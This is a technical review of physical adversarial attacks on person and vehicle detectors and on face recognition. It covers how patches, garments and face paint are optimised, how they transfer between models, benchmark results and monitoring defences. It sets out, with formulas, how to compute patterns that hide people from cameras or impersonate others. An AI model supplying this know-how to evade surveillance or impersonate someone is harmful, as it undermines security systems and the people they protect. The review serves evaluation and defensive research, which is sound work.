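# Physical adversarial attacks on object detectors and face recognition, and defences that monitor inputs

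## How camera recognition works and where a physical attack enters

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The first to draw wide attention were image files with small changes to their pixels. A physically realisable attack instead uses a real object or marking, such as a printed patch held against the chest, a patterned garment, a spectacle frame or face paint. The attacker has no access to the image file and relies on a camera to capture the pattern. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts the printed eyeglass frames made by Sharif and colleagues in 2016 among the first such attacks. The frames made face recognition models either miss the wearer or mistake them for somebody else. Much of the work since then has targeted face recognition and object detectors, which find people, vehicles and signs in a scene.

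### One frame through an object detector

An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It starts with far more boxes than there are objects. In the usual sequence, described in *MetaDetect* (2020), the network computes a fixed number of candidate boxes, whatever the image contains. The software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold and then removes duplicates.

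The dense version of YOLO26, a current detector, produces 8,400 candidates per image, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Its makers call the YOLO family the most widely deployed in industry. Two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify them, begin with between a thousand and a million boxes, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). In some detectors, the score has two parts. YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family, uses an objectness score for how likely the box is to hold any object and a class score for what the object is, as described in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019). An attacker can try to lower either score.

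The duplicate removal step is called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats the process with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. *Soft-NMS* (2017) explains that without this step, every extra box on an object that already has a correct one would count as a false detection. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, and one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, they share 18,000 of the 22,000 pixels they cover, which gives an IoU of 0.82. Ultralytics' documentation for its detectors gives a default confidence threshold of 0.25 and a default IoU limit of 0.5, so the lower-scoring of those two boxes would be deleted. YOLO26 also has an output stage that needs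 no suppression and returns at most 300 boxes, but most detectors built on convolutional networks still use non-maximum suppression.

Suppose a detector produces three candidates for a pedestrian, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.22. The threshold of 0.25 removes the third, suppression removes the second, and one box remains. To hide the pedestrian, an attacker has to push the score of every candidate on that pedestrian below 0.25, because any that remains counts as a detection. NIST gives this as the reason detectors are harder to attack than models that assign one label to a whole image. The attacker doesn't need to bring the scores close to zero, however, because the threshold also removes a candidate that scores 0.24.

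### One face through a recognition system

Face recognition also begins with detection. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of the technology as a whole, gives the size of the data at each stage of a typical modern system. A surveillance frame holds about 2 million pixel values. The system finds a face in the frame and marks five landmarks on it, then uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. This produces an aligned image of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), which the recognition model converts into a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The system compares this embedding with a stored one to get a single similarity score, which it uses to decide whether the faces match.

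The comparison is usually cosine similarity. For a new embedding x and an enrolled embedding y,

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where the numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, as *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) does, and then the numerator is all that remains.

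Suppose an embedding had three numbers instead of 512, and the enrolled embedding were (0.8, 0.6, 0). A new photograph of the same person gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger gives (0, 0.28, 0.96), and the similarity is 0.17. With a match threshold of 0.35, the value in the surveillance system of *City Sentinel* (2026), the new photograph matches and the stranger does not. If the enrolled person wears a pattern that moves the embedding to (0, 0.6, 0.8), the similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.36. This is above the threshold, so the system still recognises the wearer.

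With a stricter threshold, the same pattern would have worked. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) describes a crowd-monitoring system that searches for missing people and uses a threshold of 0.72. On 200 test pairs, this gave a precision of 0.93 (93% of the reported matches were correct) and a recall of 0.81 (the system found 81% of the true matches). Differently trained models score on different scales, so a threshold of 0.72 in one system cannot be compared directly with 0.35 in another. Even so, a claim that a pattern defeats face recognition is hard to judge without knowing the threshold.

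### Between the printer and the model

A digital attack edits pixels after the camera has captured the image. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) writes this as x_adv = x + δ, where x is the image and δ is a small change that can affect every pixel. It writes a physical attack as x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p. The mask M is 1 where the pattern p lies and 0 elsewhere, so the attacker can change only the region that p covers. The change within that region can be as strong as the attacker likes, and an adversarial patch is usually easy to see.

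The second formula still describes an image on a computer, but a physical attack turns that file into an object, which a camera then turns back into a file. Wang and colleagues call this process "virtual-to-real-to-virtual". Both steps lose information. In the first, printers differ in resolution, and paper and silk hold ink differently. For the second, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) points to the lens and the camera's image processor, which alter the pattern before any recognition model receives it, and to changes in distance, angle and light.

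Distance alone can severely degrade the pattern a camera records. The patch made by Thys and colleagues was about 40 centimetres across. On a person 1.7 metres tall who fills 200 pixels of the frame's height, it spans about 47 pixels. When the same person is farther away and fills only 50 pixels, the patch spans about 12, and any fine detail the attack relied on is lost. Attackers therefore simulate such changes while optimising the pattern.

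People who secure biometric systems make a similar distinction between presentation attacks and injection attacks. A presentation attack shows the camera a false or altered subject, such as a photograph, a mask or a printed pattern. Adversarial glasses are one example. An injection attack replaces the camera's feed with other images. This avoids all the losses just described, but the attacker has to break into the device or the connection.

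### What the attacker wants and knows

A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, note that such ghost objects can flood a surveillance system and distract its operators. They add that software that follows people from frame to frame may keep detecting a person but attach the wrong identity to the track.

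Against face recognition, the corresponding goals are dodging (not being recognised as oneself) and impersonation (being recognised as a chosen other person). Impersonation is much more constrained, because it has to raise the similarity to one particular person's stored face above the match threshold, while dodging only has to lower the similarity to the attacker's own. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

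Attacks are also classified by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. NIST regards this as a very strong assumption but justifies it as a test of the worst case. Its definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, sometimes with scores and sometimes only the final decision. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some attacks fall between the two, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its trained parameters.

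Someone who walks past a street camera, however, sees none of the system's output. They can only use a transfer attack, in which they compute the pattern on a model they have and hope it also works on the one behind the camera. Phone unlocking and online identity checks do reveal whether an attempt succeeded, so an attacker can try repeatedly.

### Counting successes

Four measures recur in this field, and a made-up set of ten images shows how they differ. Five images contain one person each and five contain nobody. A detector processes the set twice, and in the second pass each of the five people holds a patch. The table gives the highest "person" score in each image.

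| Image | Person present? | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | yes | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | no box |
| 6 | no (a coat on a stand) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7–10 | no | no box | no box |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds all five people without the patch, a true positive rate (also called recall) of 100%. It also reports a person in one of the five empty scenes, a false positive rate of 20%. With the patch, it finds two of the five people, so the true positive rate drops to 40%. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal, is three out of five, or 60%.

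Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. To compute it, an evaluator goes through the boxes from highest score to lowest and, each time a box finds a new person, records the share of boxes so far that were correct. AP is the average of those shares over all the people, with a zero for anyone the detector never found. Without the patch the shares are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/6, and AP is 0.97. With the patch they are 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 0, and AP is 0.64. (Some benchmarks smooth the shares first, which changes the figures slightly.) The patch hides 60% of the people at the working threshold but lowers AP by only a third, because AP still counts boxes scored 0.40 and 0.30, which the operator would never see. Papers that report AP are therefore hard to compare with papers that report the share of people hidden at a working threshold.

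AP also has no natural pass mark. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, which are good scores for a standard test set with many object classes and strict criteria for how tightly a box must fit.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) explains that the similarity threshold in face recognition determines the error rates in the same way. A false positive occurs when the system accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false negative occurs when it rejects two photographs of the same person.

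The two rates also describe a monitor that flags suspect images. If it flags four of five patched images and one of five clean ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%. Even a small false positive rate can make a monitor unusable on video. A camera that delivers 25 frames a second produces 90,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 900 false alarms an hour.

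### Why a success rate needs a control

A sheet of cardboard covers part of a person's body regardless of what is printed on it, so some of an attack's measured success may come from the covering alone. Repeating the trial with an unoptimised pattern of the same size would test this.

In 2019, Thys and colleagues compared optimised patches with random noise by pasting both digitally into photographs of pedestrians. Recall without a patch was 100% by construction, because they used the detector's own output as the ground truth. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87.14% and the best optimised patch lowered it to 26.46%, so most of that drop came from the optimised pattern. Another patch, optimised only against the class score, lowered recall to 77.58%. Random noise accounts for over half of this smaller drop, so reporting the result without the noise comparison would overstate the effect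 of the optimisation.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested face paint on 20 volunteers, using photographs and ten recognition models. Mean accuracy in recognising two photographs as the same person was 0.995 with bare faces, 0.949 with a random pattern, and 0.802 and 0.828 with two optimised patterns. About a quarter of the drop to 0.802 would therefore have occurred with any paint of that kind. The optimised patterns generally moved the similarity scores towards the match threshold, but often not past it.

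A single random pattern may be too few to serve as a control for an optimised one. In a digital test, Borsukiewicz and colleagues laid 100 random patterns over photographs of 100 people. For one version of FaceNet, an older model, accuracy averaged 0.844 across the random patterns, but one of them lowered it to 0.270. Patterns optimised on that same model lowered it to 0.135 or less. A researcher who used only the most disruptive random pattern as a control would have greatly understated the effect of optimisation. Choosing the most effective of 100 random patterns is also, in effect, a form of optimisation.

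### Where a monitor can look, and what counts as evidence

Input monitoring means examining a model's current or past inputs for signs of attack. A monitor can check a single image for a patch, which may have an odd texture or an outsized influence on the result. It can also follow a stretch of video and compare it with other sensors. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest watching for broken tracks, sudden switches of identity, and disagreement between a visible-light camera and a thermal one. For faces, this kind of monitoring also includes liveness checks. Finally, a monitor can search the log of past queries. An attacker who needs hundreds of queries to develop a pattern leaves hundreds of related queries in the log, provided that they go to the system under attack and not to the attacker's own copy of it.

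The evidence on attacks and monitors comes from tests that differ in realism. Researchers can compare many patterns fairly by pasting them into stored images, but this leaves out the effects of printing and weather. Laboratory trials include these effects. In the usual trial, as Wang and colleagues describe it, volunteers wear the printed object and researchers feed the photographs to open models or commercial recognition services. Such trials can show that an attack works at stated distances and in stated lighting. Tests on a finished phone or car include everything the manufacturer has built around the model, but the tester often cannot tell which part resisted the attack, and a software update may make the result out of date.

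Incident reports and practitioners' accounts are the main evidence of what attackers do outside the laboratory. An absence of reported attacks is hard to interpret, because a successful hiding attack raises no alarm. The most important test of a monitor is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence in use. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that it holds against every attack within stated limits, but it is an open question whether a real patch or garment stays within them.

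## How an attack pattern is computed

An attacker computes a pattern in much the same way as engineers train a neural network, except that the network stays fixed and the picture changes. In the classic digital problem, as set out by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that alters the answer of a model f:

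minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

A change that small is often lost when the pattern is printed and photographed. For a physical attack, the attacker instead searches for the bounded, strongly coloured pattern that works best across many photographs.

### The common objective

Most published methods solve some version of one optimisation problem. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write it with one penalty term, and Thys and colleagues use a second. With both, it is

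p* = argmin over p of E[ L(f(A(x, p, t))) ] + α · TV(p) + β · NPS(p)

where

- p is the pattern, a grid of coloured pixels, and p* is the best one;
- x is a photograph from a collection, such as street scenes with pedestrians;
- t is a random transformation from a chosen range, such as a rotation or a change in brightness;
- A pastes the transformed pattern onto the photograph;
- f is the model, and L is a loss computed from its output, usually its score for the right answer;
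- E is the average over photographs and transformations;
- TV and NPS are penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours, and α and β set their weights.

The search usually starts from random noise. The attacker's software pastes the current pattern onto a batch of photographs, runs the model and computes a gradient, which gives how much a slight change to each pixel of the pattern would change the loss. It then adjusts each pixel slightly to lower the loss and repeats this with new photographs. Computing the gradient requires white-box access to a model, though not necessarily the one under attack.

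The search may not find the best pattern, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran it ten times per model from different random starts. In their generated test images, one pattern restricted to a set of permitted colours beat two unrestricted ones, even though the unrestricted searches could have found the same pattern. They attribute this to searches that stopped at a local optimum.

### Different losses for detectors and faces

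To attack a detector, Thys and colleagues used the highest objectness score in the image as the loss. In the earlier example of a pedestrian with candidate boxes at 0.91, 0.84 and 0.22, the loss is 0.91, and the first steps lower that score. Once it falls below 0.84, the second box has the highest score, so the search starts lowering that one. Minimising the maximum therefore suits a hiding attack, which fails if the detector keeps even one box.

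Newer clothing attacks often use a slightly different loss. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), for example, minimises the "person" score of the box that best overlaps the real person. This loss ignores boxes elsewhere in the scene, but even when it is low, another box on the same person may still score above the threshold.

The choice of score in the loss also affects what the pattern looks like. When Thys and colleagues included the class score, the resulting patches tended to make the detector label a person as another class, and one patch resembled a teddy bear. They point out that such a patch is less likely to work on a detector whose training data had no teddy bears. Lowering the objectness score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a particular substitute class.

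A dodging attack has no boxes to suppress. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, minimise

cos(F₁(A(x, p)), F₁(x)) + … + cos(F_N(A(x, p)), F_N(x))

where x is the attacker's own photograph, F₁ to F_N are N known face recognition models, and each cosine compares the face embedding with the pattern to the embedding without it. For impersonation, the attacker would use the target person's embedding in place of their own and maximise the similarity. The face itself has to remain detectable, since the aim is to pass as an unknown person and not to vanish, so Leonenkova and colleagues also measured how confidently the camera still found a face.

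This formula does not include the match threshold. The threshold varies so much with the purpose of the system that *AdvHat* (2019), which tested a printed sticker worn on a hat, reported similarities instead of a dodging success rate.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

The average E in the objective makes a pattern tolerant of real-world variation. Sharif and colleagues used a simple form of it for their 2016 eyeglass frames. They collected photographs of the wearer and looked for a single colouring that worked on all of them, as *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) generalised the idea and named it expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of distortions that the camera might introduce, draws a few at random at each step, and follows the average gradient.

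The table gives a toy example of a detector's highest "person" score for each of three patterns in three viewing conditions. The detector reports a person when this score is 0.25 or above.

| Pattern | 3 m, facing the camera | 3 m, body turned | 9 m, facing the camera | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

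An attacker who optimised only for the first condition would choose A, which works very well there but is useless in the other two. Averaging across the three conditions rules out A, but it also selects C over B, even though B hides the wearer in all three conditions and C in only two. The average only approximates the attacker's goal, because it can improve when a score that is already low enough to hide the wearer falls further.

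Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, address this for video, where one bad frame can reveal the wearer. They weight each frame by exp(γ · L), where L is the frame's loss and γ is a constant, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The frames in which the detector is most confident then count most. If the three conditions above were frames and γ were 5, the third would get a weight of 0.80 for pattern C. C's weighted loss would be 0.40, against 0.22 for B, so the search would select B.

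Athalye and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier that is now old. In simulation, they optimised 1,000 flat images, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and the classifier reported that class in 96.4% of random views on average. For 200 textures on simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59.

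The method has two limits, which its developers acknowledge. The pattern is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range of transformations, and a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. A patch can already use any colour at full strength, so a wider range probably weakens its effect in each condition instead. The patches made by Thys and colleagues show the first limit. The software always placed them at the centre of the person during optimisation, and in most of the failures in the test images, the patch was off centre.

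### Smoothness and printable colours

The two penalties deal with problems in manufacture and capture. Neither a printer nor a camera reproduces sharp differences between neighbouring pixels well. The total-variation penalty therefore adds up those differences over the whole pattern:

TV(p) = Σ √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

where p_{i,j} is the pixel in row i and column j. Take a pattern of four by four pixels, half of them black (0) and half white (1). Arranged as a chessboard, it has a total variation of about 18.7. With all the black pixels on the left and the white ones on the right, the value is 4. The penalty therefore favours large areas of colour over speckle.

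Most attacks on detectors and faces include this smoothness penalty, but evidence that it helps is limited. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, made many patches with and without it and found a negligible difference in digital tests. Any benefit would therefore have to appear in front of a camera. Leonenkova and colleagues displayed their patterns on a phone screen, where they expected smoothness to matter less than on paper. The patterns made with the penalty still succeeded somewhat more often against a real camera, but with five volunteers this could be chance.

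The non-printability penalty concerns colour. Printers can produce only some of the colours that an image file can hold, and a vivid green on the screen may come out dull on cloth. In the version used by Thys and colleagues,

NPS(p) = Σ min |p_{i,j} − c|

where the minimum is over all colours c in a list of printable ones. Each pixel thus adds its distance from the nearest colour the printer can make. If a pixel is pure green, (0, 1, 0), and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.3), it adds 0.44.

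Zhou and colleagues avoided unprintable colours by restricting the search to a small palette that they had already converted to printer inks and back. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so no fixed list would have been right. They treated the colour error as one more random transformation.

Bagley and colleagues showed their patches on a screen and dropped the penalty. They also made a version of the patch by Thys and colleagues without it. The detector's AP was 44.6 out of 100 with this version and 25.0 with the original, so the new patch was weaker, even though a search with fewer restrictions should produce a stronger attack when tested on a computer. Variation between runs could explain this, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods when each is represented by a single patch.

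### What distance does to fine detail

The size of a patch in the image follows from simple geometry:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 40 centimetres wide spans about 133 pixels (1,000 × 0.4 ÷ 3) at 3 metres and about 44 pixels at 9 metres, so its area in the image falls to a ninth. Many systems also shrink the frame before the detector receives it. The last column below assumes a reduction from 1,920 to 640 pixels in width.

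| Part of the pattern | At 3 m | At 9 m | At 9 m, after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole patch, 40 cm | 133 pixels | 44 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Block of colour, 5 cm | 17 pixels | 5.6 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| Stripe, 1 cm | 3.3 pixels | 1.1 pixels | 0.4 pixels |

A camera needs at least two pixels to record one dark and one light stripe. The one-centimetre stripes are clear at 3 metres and barely recordable at 9 metres. After the image is shrunk, each pixel covers more than two stripes, which blend into a nearly even grey. Any part of the attack that depended on the stripes is lost, but the five-centimetre blocks are still just distinguishable.

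Bagley and colleagues designed their method to reduce the damage to a pattern when a camera or a resizing step mixes neighbouring pixels. At every step of the search, they group the pattern's pixels into blocks of uniform colour with hard edges, which lose less in this mixing. The search adjusts both the edges and the colours of the blocks. Patterns that are too coarse work poorly, however. In digital tests, the attack was weak with fewer than about 1,000 blocks and stopped improving beyond that number.

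People are also harder to detect from farther away when there is no patch. Bagley and colleagues filmed life-sized cardboard figures from 2 to 9 metres away, with a screen showing the patches. Detection scores fell with distance even when the screen was blank or showed random noise, and the additional effect of the optimised patches tended to shrink. A low score at 9 metres is therefore weak evidence that a patch works unless the same scene has also been measured without it.

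### Wrapping a pattern around a simulated body

A flat patch on the chest does little when the wearer turns away, so adversarial clothing has the pattern over the whole garment. Because cloth curves, folds and hides parts of itself, a flat picture pasted onto photographs doesn't resemble what a camera would record. Attackers therefore simulate a dressed body in three dimensions.

*AdvSerial* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Software first unwraps the surface of a garment into a flat map, so that each point on the cloth corresponds to a point on the map, and places the pattern on the map. It then moves the dressed figure through human poses and renders it against a photographic background. The detector processes the rendered picture, and the software propagates the gradient back through the renderer to the flat map.

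Athalye and colleagues note that once the pose, the light and the camera are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the texture plus a constant. Rendering can then be written as Mx + b, where x is the texture, M maps texture pixels to pixels in the picture, and b is the background. The software recomputes M and b for every new pose. In the common objective, rendering is another transformation t.

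Recent methods differ mainly in how much of the world they simulate. *UV-Attack* (2025) draws poses from a statistical model of how people stand and move, so that the pattern is computed for poses missing from the original photographs as well. It also repeats one pattern across the body so that part of it is likely to face the camera. Zhou and colleagues simulate a walking figure in cloth of varying softness, stiffness and weight. Wang and colleagues vary the lighting on their figure and place it in street scenes altered to show sun, rain, dusk and night.

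Wang and colleagues also build the garment from small tiles. They argue that an attack optimised as one large design depends on the whole design being visible, so a fold or a crossed arm can break it. Each tile has its own adjustable shapes, and they search for the best tile for each position. The choice of tile is discrete and provides no gradient, so they optimise a probability for each tile in each position and gradually push these probabilities towards 0 or 1.

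### Natural-looking patterns

Optimising every pixel directly tends to produce garish patterns that a guard would notice. The smoothness penalty does not prevent this, as *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) observes. One remedy is to optimise the input of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, instead of the pixels. If G is the generator and z is the list of numbers it takes as input, the attacker sets p = G(z) and optimises z. Every candidate is then a picture the generator can produce, such as one of a dog or a flower.

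Using a generator to keep the pattern natural-looking shrinks the search space, and the strongest attack may not look like anything natural. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, describe effectiveness, stealth and robustness as a trilemma in which existing methods usually compromise. Other methods achieve an acceptable appearance without a generator. Zhou and colleagues start from product photographs of real clothes and search for ways to rearrange their colours, and Wang and colleagues aim for something like ordinary camouflage.

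Borsukiewicz and colleagues simplified the pattern the most, because it had to be painted on a face. Their search adjusts only the colours, angle and width of stripes or chevrons. A painter will get all three slightly wrong, so they tested ten slight variations of each optimised pattern. Recognition accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for most models, but by about four points for three of the ten models.

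For faces, natural-looking patterns may have a second advantage. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), keeping a pattern close to natural facial features makes the attacker's model and the target model respond to it more similarly. This is plausible because all face recognition models have to respond to real facial features, while an odd speckle may affect only the model the attacker used to find it.

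### Optimising against several known models

Attackers often average over several models for the same reason that they average over viewing conditions. A commercial camera provides no gradients and permits few queries, as Leonenkova and colleagues note, so the attacker is left with a transfer attack, in which the pattern is computed on other models. If the loss is a sum over three models, a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one lowers only one term, while a pattern that interferes with something all three rely on lowers every term. A fourth model is then more likely to rely on the same thing.

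This argument is probabilistic, and it is strongest when the unknown model resembles the known ones. Bagley and colleagues tested other detectors against the patch of Thys and colleagues, which was optimised on YOLOv2 alone. The figures are average precision in digital tests, where every detector scores 100 without a patch.

| Detector | Random patch | Optimised patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
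| YOLOv2 (used for the optimisation) | 92.2 | 25.0 | 67.2 |
| YOLOv5s (small) | 93.8 | 33.3 | 60.5 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 21.9 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88.4 | 80.7 | 7.7 |

The patch transferred well to a small version of a model related to the original, but it had little more effect than random noise on the largest version. A patch therefore won't necessarily transfer to other models in the same family.

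It is also unclear which models an attacker should optimise on. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found, using generated face images, that the best unrestricted patterns came from a complex model, while the best colour-restricted ones came from simpler models. Some patterns worked better on a different model than on the one used to compute them. Leonenkova and colleagues optimised patches on three models together and did better than three earlier methods in tests with a real camera. However, their patches also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several models.

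### Simulation and real photographs

The optimisation theory gives a fairly definite prediction that a pattern should weaken with distance, outside the conditions its maker simulated, and on unfamiliar models. Its predictions of how much the pattern will weaken are much less definite. Athalye and colleagues concede that nobody can reproduce the true range of physical conditions without modelling all the physics perfectly, and that their own simulation was a crude approximation. Autofocus and a manufacturer's undisclosed image processing, for example, are difficult to include.

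Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their best face pattern both in simulation and on painted volunteers. Across ten models, mean recognition accuracy was 0.262 when an image generator added the pattern to existing photographs and 0.802 on the volunteers. Part of this gap probably arose because the volunteers' photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which made their faces easy to recognise to begin with. The simulation ranked the patterns in the same order as the physical trial, but that trial included only three of them.

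For detectors, the tests with cardboard figures showed a rough decline with distance, with large spikes that Bagley and colleagues could not fully explain, though they suggest lighting and losses in the camera as causes. They also physically tested their patches on detectors they had not optimised against, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

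## Trials against detectors of people and vehicles

Since 2019, researchers have tried adversarial patches and clothing on dozens of object detectors. They usually paste the pattern into stored images first, then print it and film it on a person or car. The filmed trials are much smaller and often have no control pattern. None of the detectors had protection against patches.

### From a cardboard patch to whole garments

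Thys and colleagues printed their 2019 patch and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies. They judged that it worked quite well, but they published only the footage, with no counts of how often it worked, so all their measurements come from patches pasted into photographs. In those digital tests, the patch often failed when it was off centre, and it transferred poorly to the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN.

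A patch printed on a shirt, unlike one on stiff card, wrinkles as the wearer moves. To simulate this in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed a person in a T-shirt printed with a chessboard and located the corners of the squares in each frame. They then computed the smooth warp, called a thin-plate spline, that moves the corners from their positions in one frame to those in another. During the optimisation, they randomly applied warps of this kind to the adversarial pattern.

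The resulting T-shirt had an ASR of 57% against YOLOv2 when printed and worn, and 74% in digital tests. The patch of Thys and colleagues, printed on a T-shirt, had an ASR of 18%. Both shirts carried an optimised pattern, so covering the chest cannot explain the difference. The warps may not explain all of it either, since Xu and colleagues also used a more detailed model of how a printer changes colours.

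*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) accounted for the curve of the body and for cloth hidden from the camera. Its printed clothes reached an attack success rate against YOLOv2 of up to 100% when the wearer stood still and 77% when the wearer moved.

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) examined whether a pattern computed using one detector also works on others. Their digital tests are among the best controlled. The table gives the average precision for people in a standard image collection, with several patches pasted on. The two versions of Faster R-CNN extract image features differently.

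| Detector | No patch | Random noise | Plain grey | Patch optimised on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (C4) | 78.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 21.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 82.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 21.5 |

The optimised patch transferred well to all three other detectors, including the type that had resisted the patch of Thys and colleagues. However, a plain grey rectangle produced about 30% of the fall in detection performance on YOLOv2 and more than half of it on Faster R-CNN. Grey also disrupted every detector more than random noise did, so a trial that uses only noise as its control can overstate the benefit of optimisation. Wu and colleagues also tried a crop from a Georges Seurat painting that resembled their YOLOv2 patch, but it did not consistently outperform grey.

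Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. A patch optimised on the C4 version of Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv3's AP only to 57.6, compared with 65.6 for a plain grey patch.

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addressed the problem that adversarial clothing becomes less effective when the wearer turns. It introduced a texture that repeats across a whole piece of cloth. T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from this cloth could hide the wearer from detectors from several directions, but they were still conspicuous. AdvCaT, a 2023 design for camouflage clothing, used an optimised pattern in the style of ordinary camouflage.

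### The same attacks in a simulator

Each group tested its attack with different people, cameras and lighting, so nobody can rank the attacks by their published success rates. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by simulating 23 attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and running 48 detectors on the resulting images.

For each attack on people or vehicles, the simulator produced 7,200 images by combining three objects, ten weather conditions, sixteen viewing directions, five distances and three locations. The scenes were the same for every attack and for two control sets, one with unaltered objects and one with objects carrying random noise. Lian and colleagues counted 8,256 evaluations, each being one detector run on one set of images. This total reflects the range of detectors and conditions and is a poor measure of variety among the targets.

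The table gives the percentage recall of five detectors on vehicles. ACTIVE, one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark, is a camouflage pattern that covers the vehicle's body.

| Detector | Unaltered | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 |
| DETR | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 |
| DDQ | 98.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 |

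Lian and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the proportion by which an attack lowers a measure such as recall, compared with unaltered objects. By this definition, ACTIVE scores 68% against Faster R-CNN, but random noise would score 43%. Most of the apparent success against this detector therefore comes from covering a car in an unusual texture. Neither the noise nor the attack has much effect on recall for YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and DDQ. YOLOv8's average precision (AP) does fall under ACTIVE, from 92.9 to 76.1, but random noise alone lowers it to 79.1.

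Attacks on person detectors did worse, and most had an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. Some results were negative because the detector found more people with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues suggest that a garish pattern can make its wearer easier to detect. The most effective attack was Hu and colleagues' repeating texture, which fits the explanation that flat patches fail when the camera can be anywhere around the body.

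These results are much weaker than those in the original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute the gap to newer detectors and harsher conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant positions, the attacks they re-ran on YOLOv7 became noticeably more effective. An attack that fails on the benchmark as a whole may therefore still work at close range in daylight, which is enough for some attackers.

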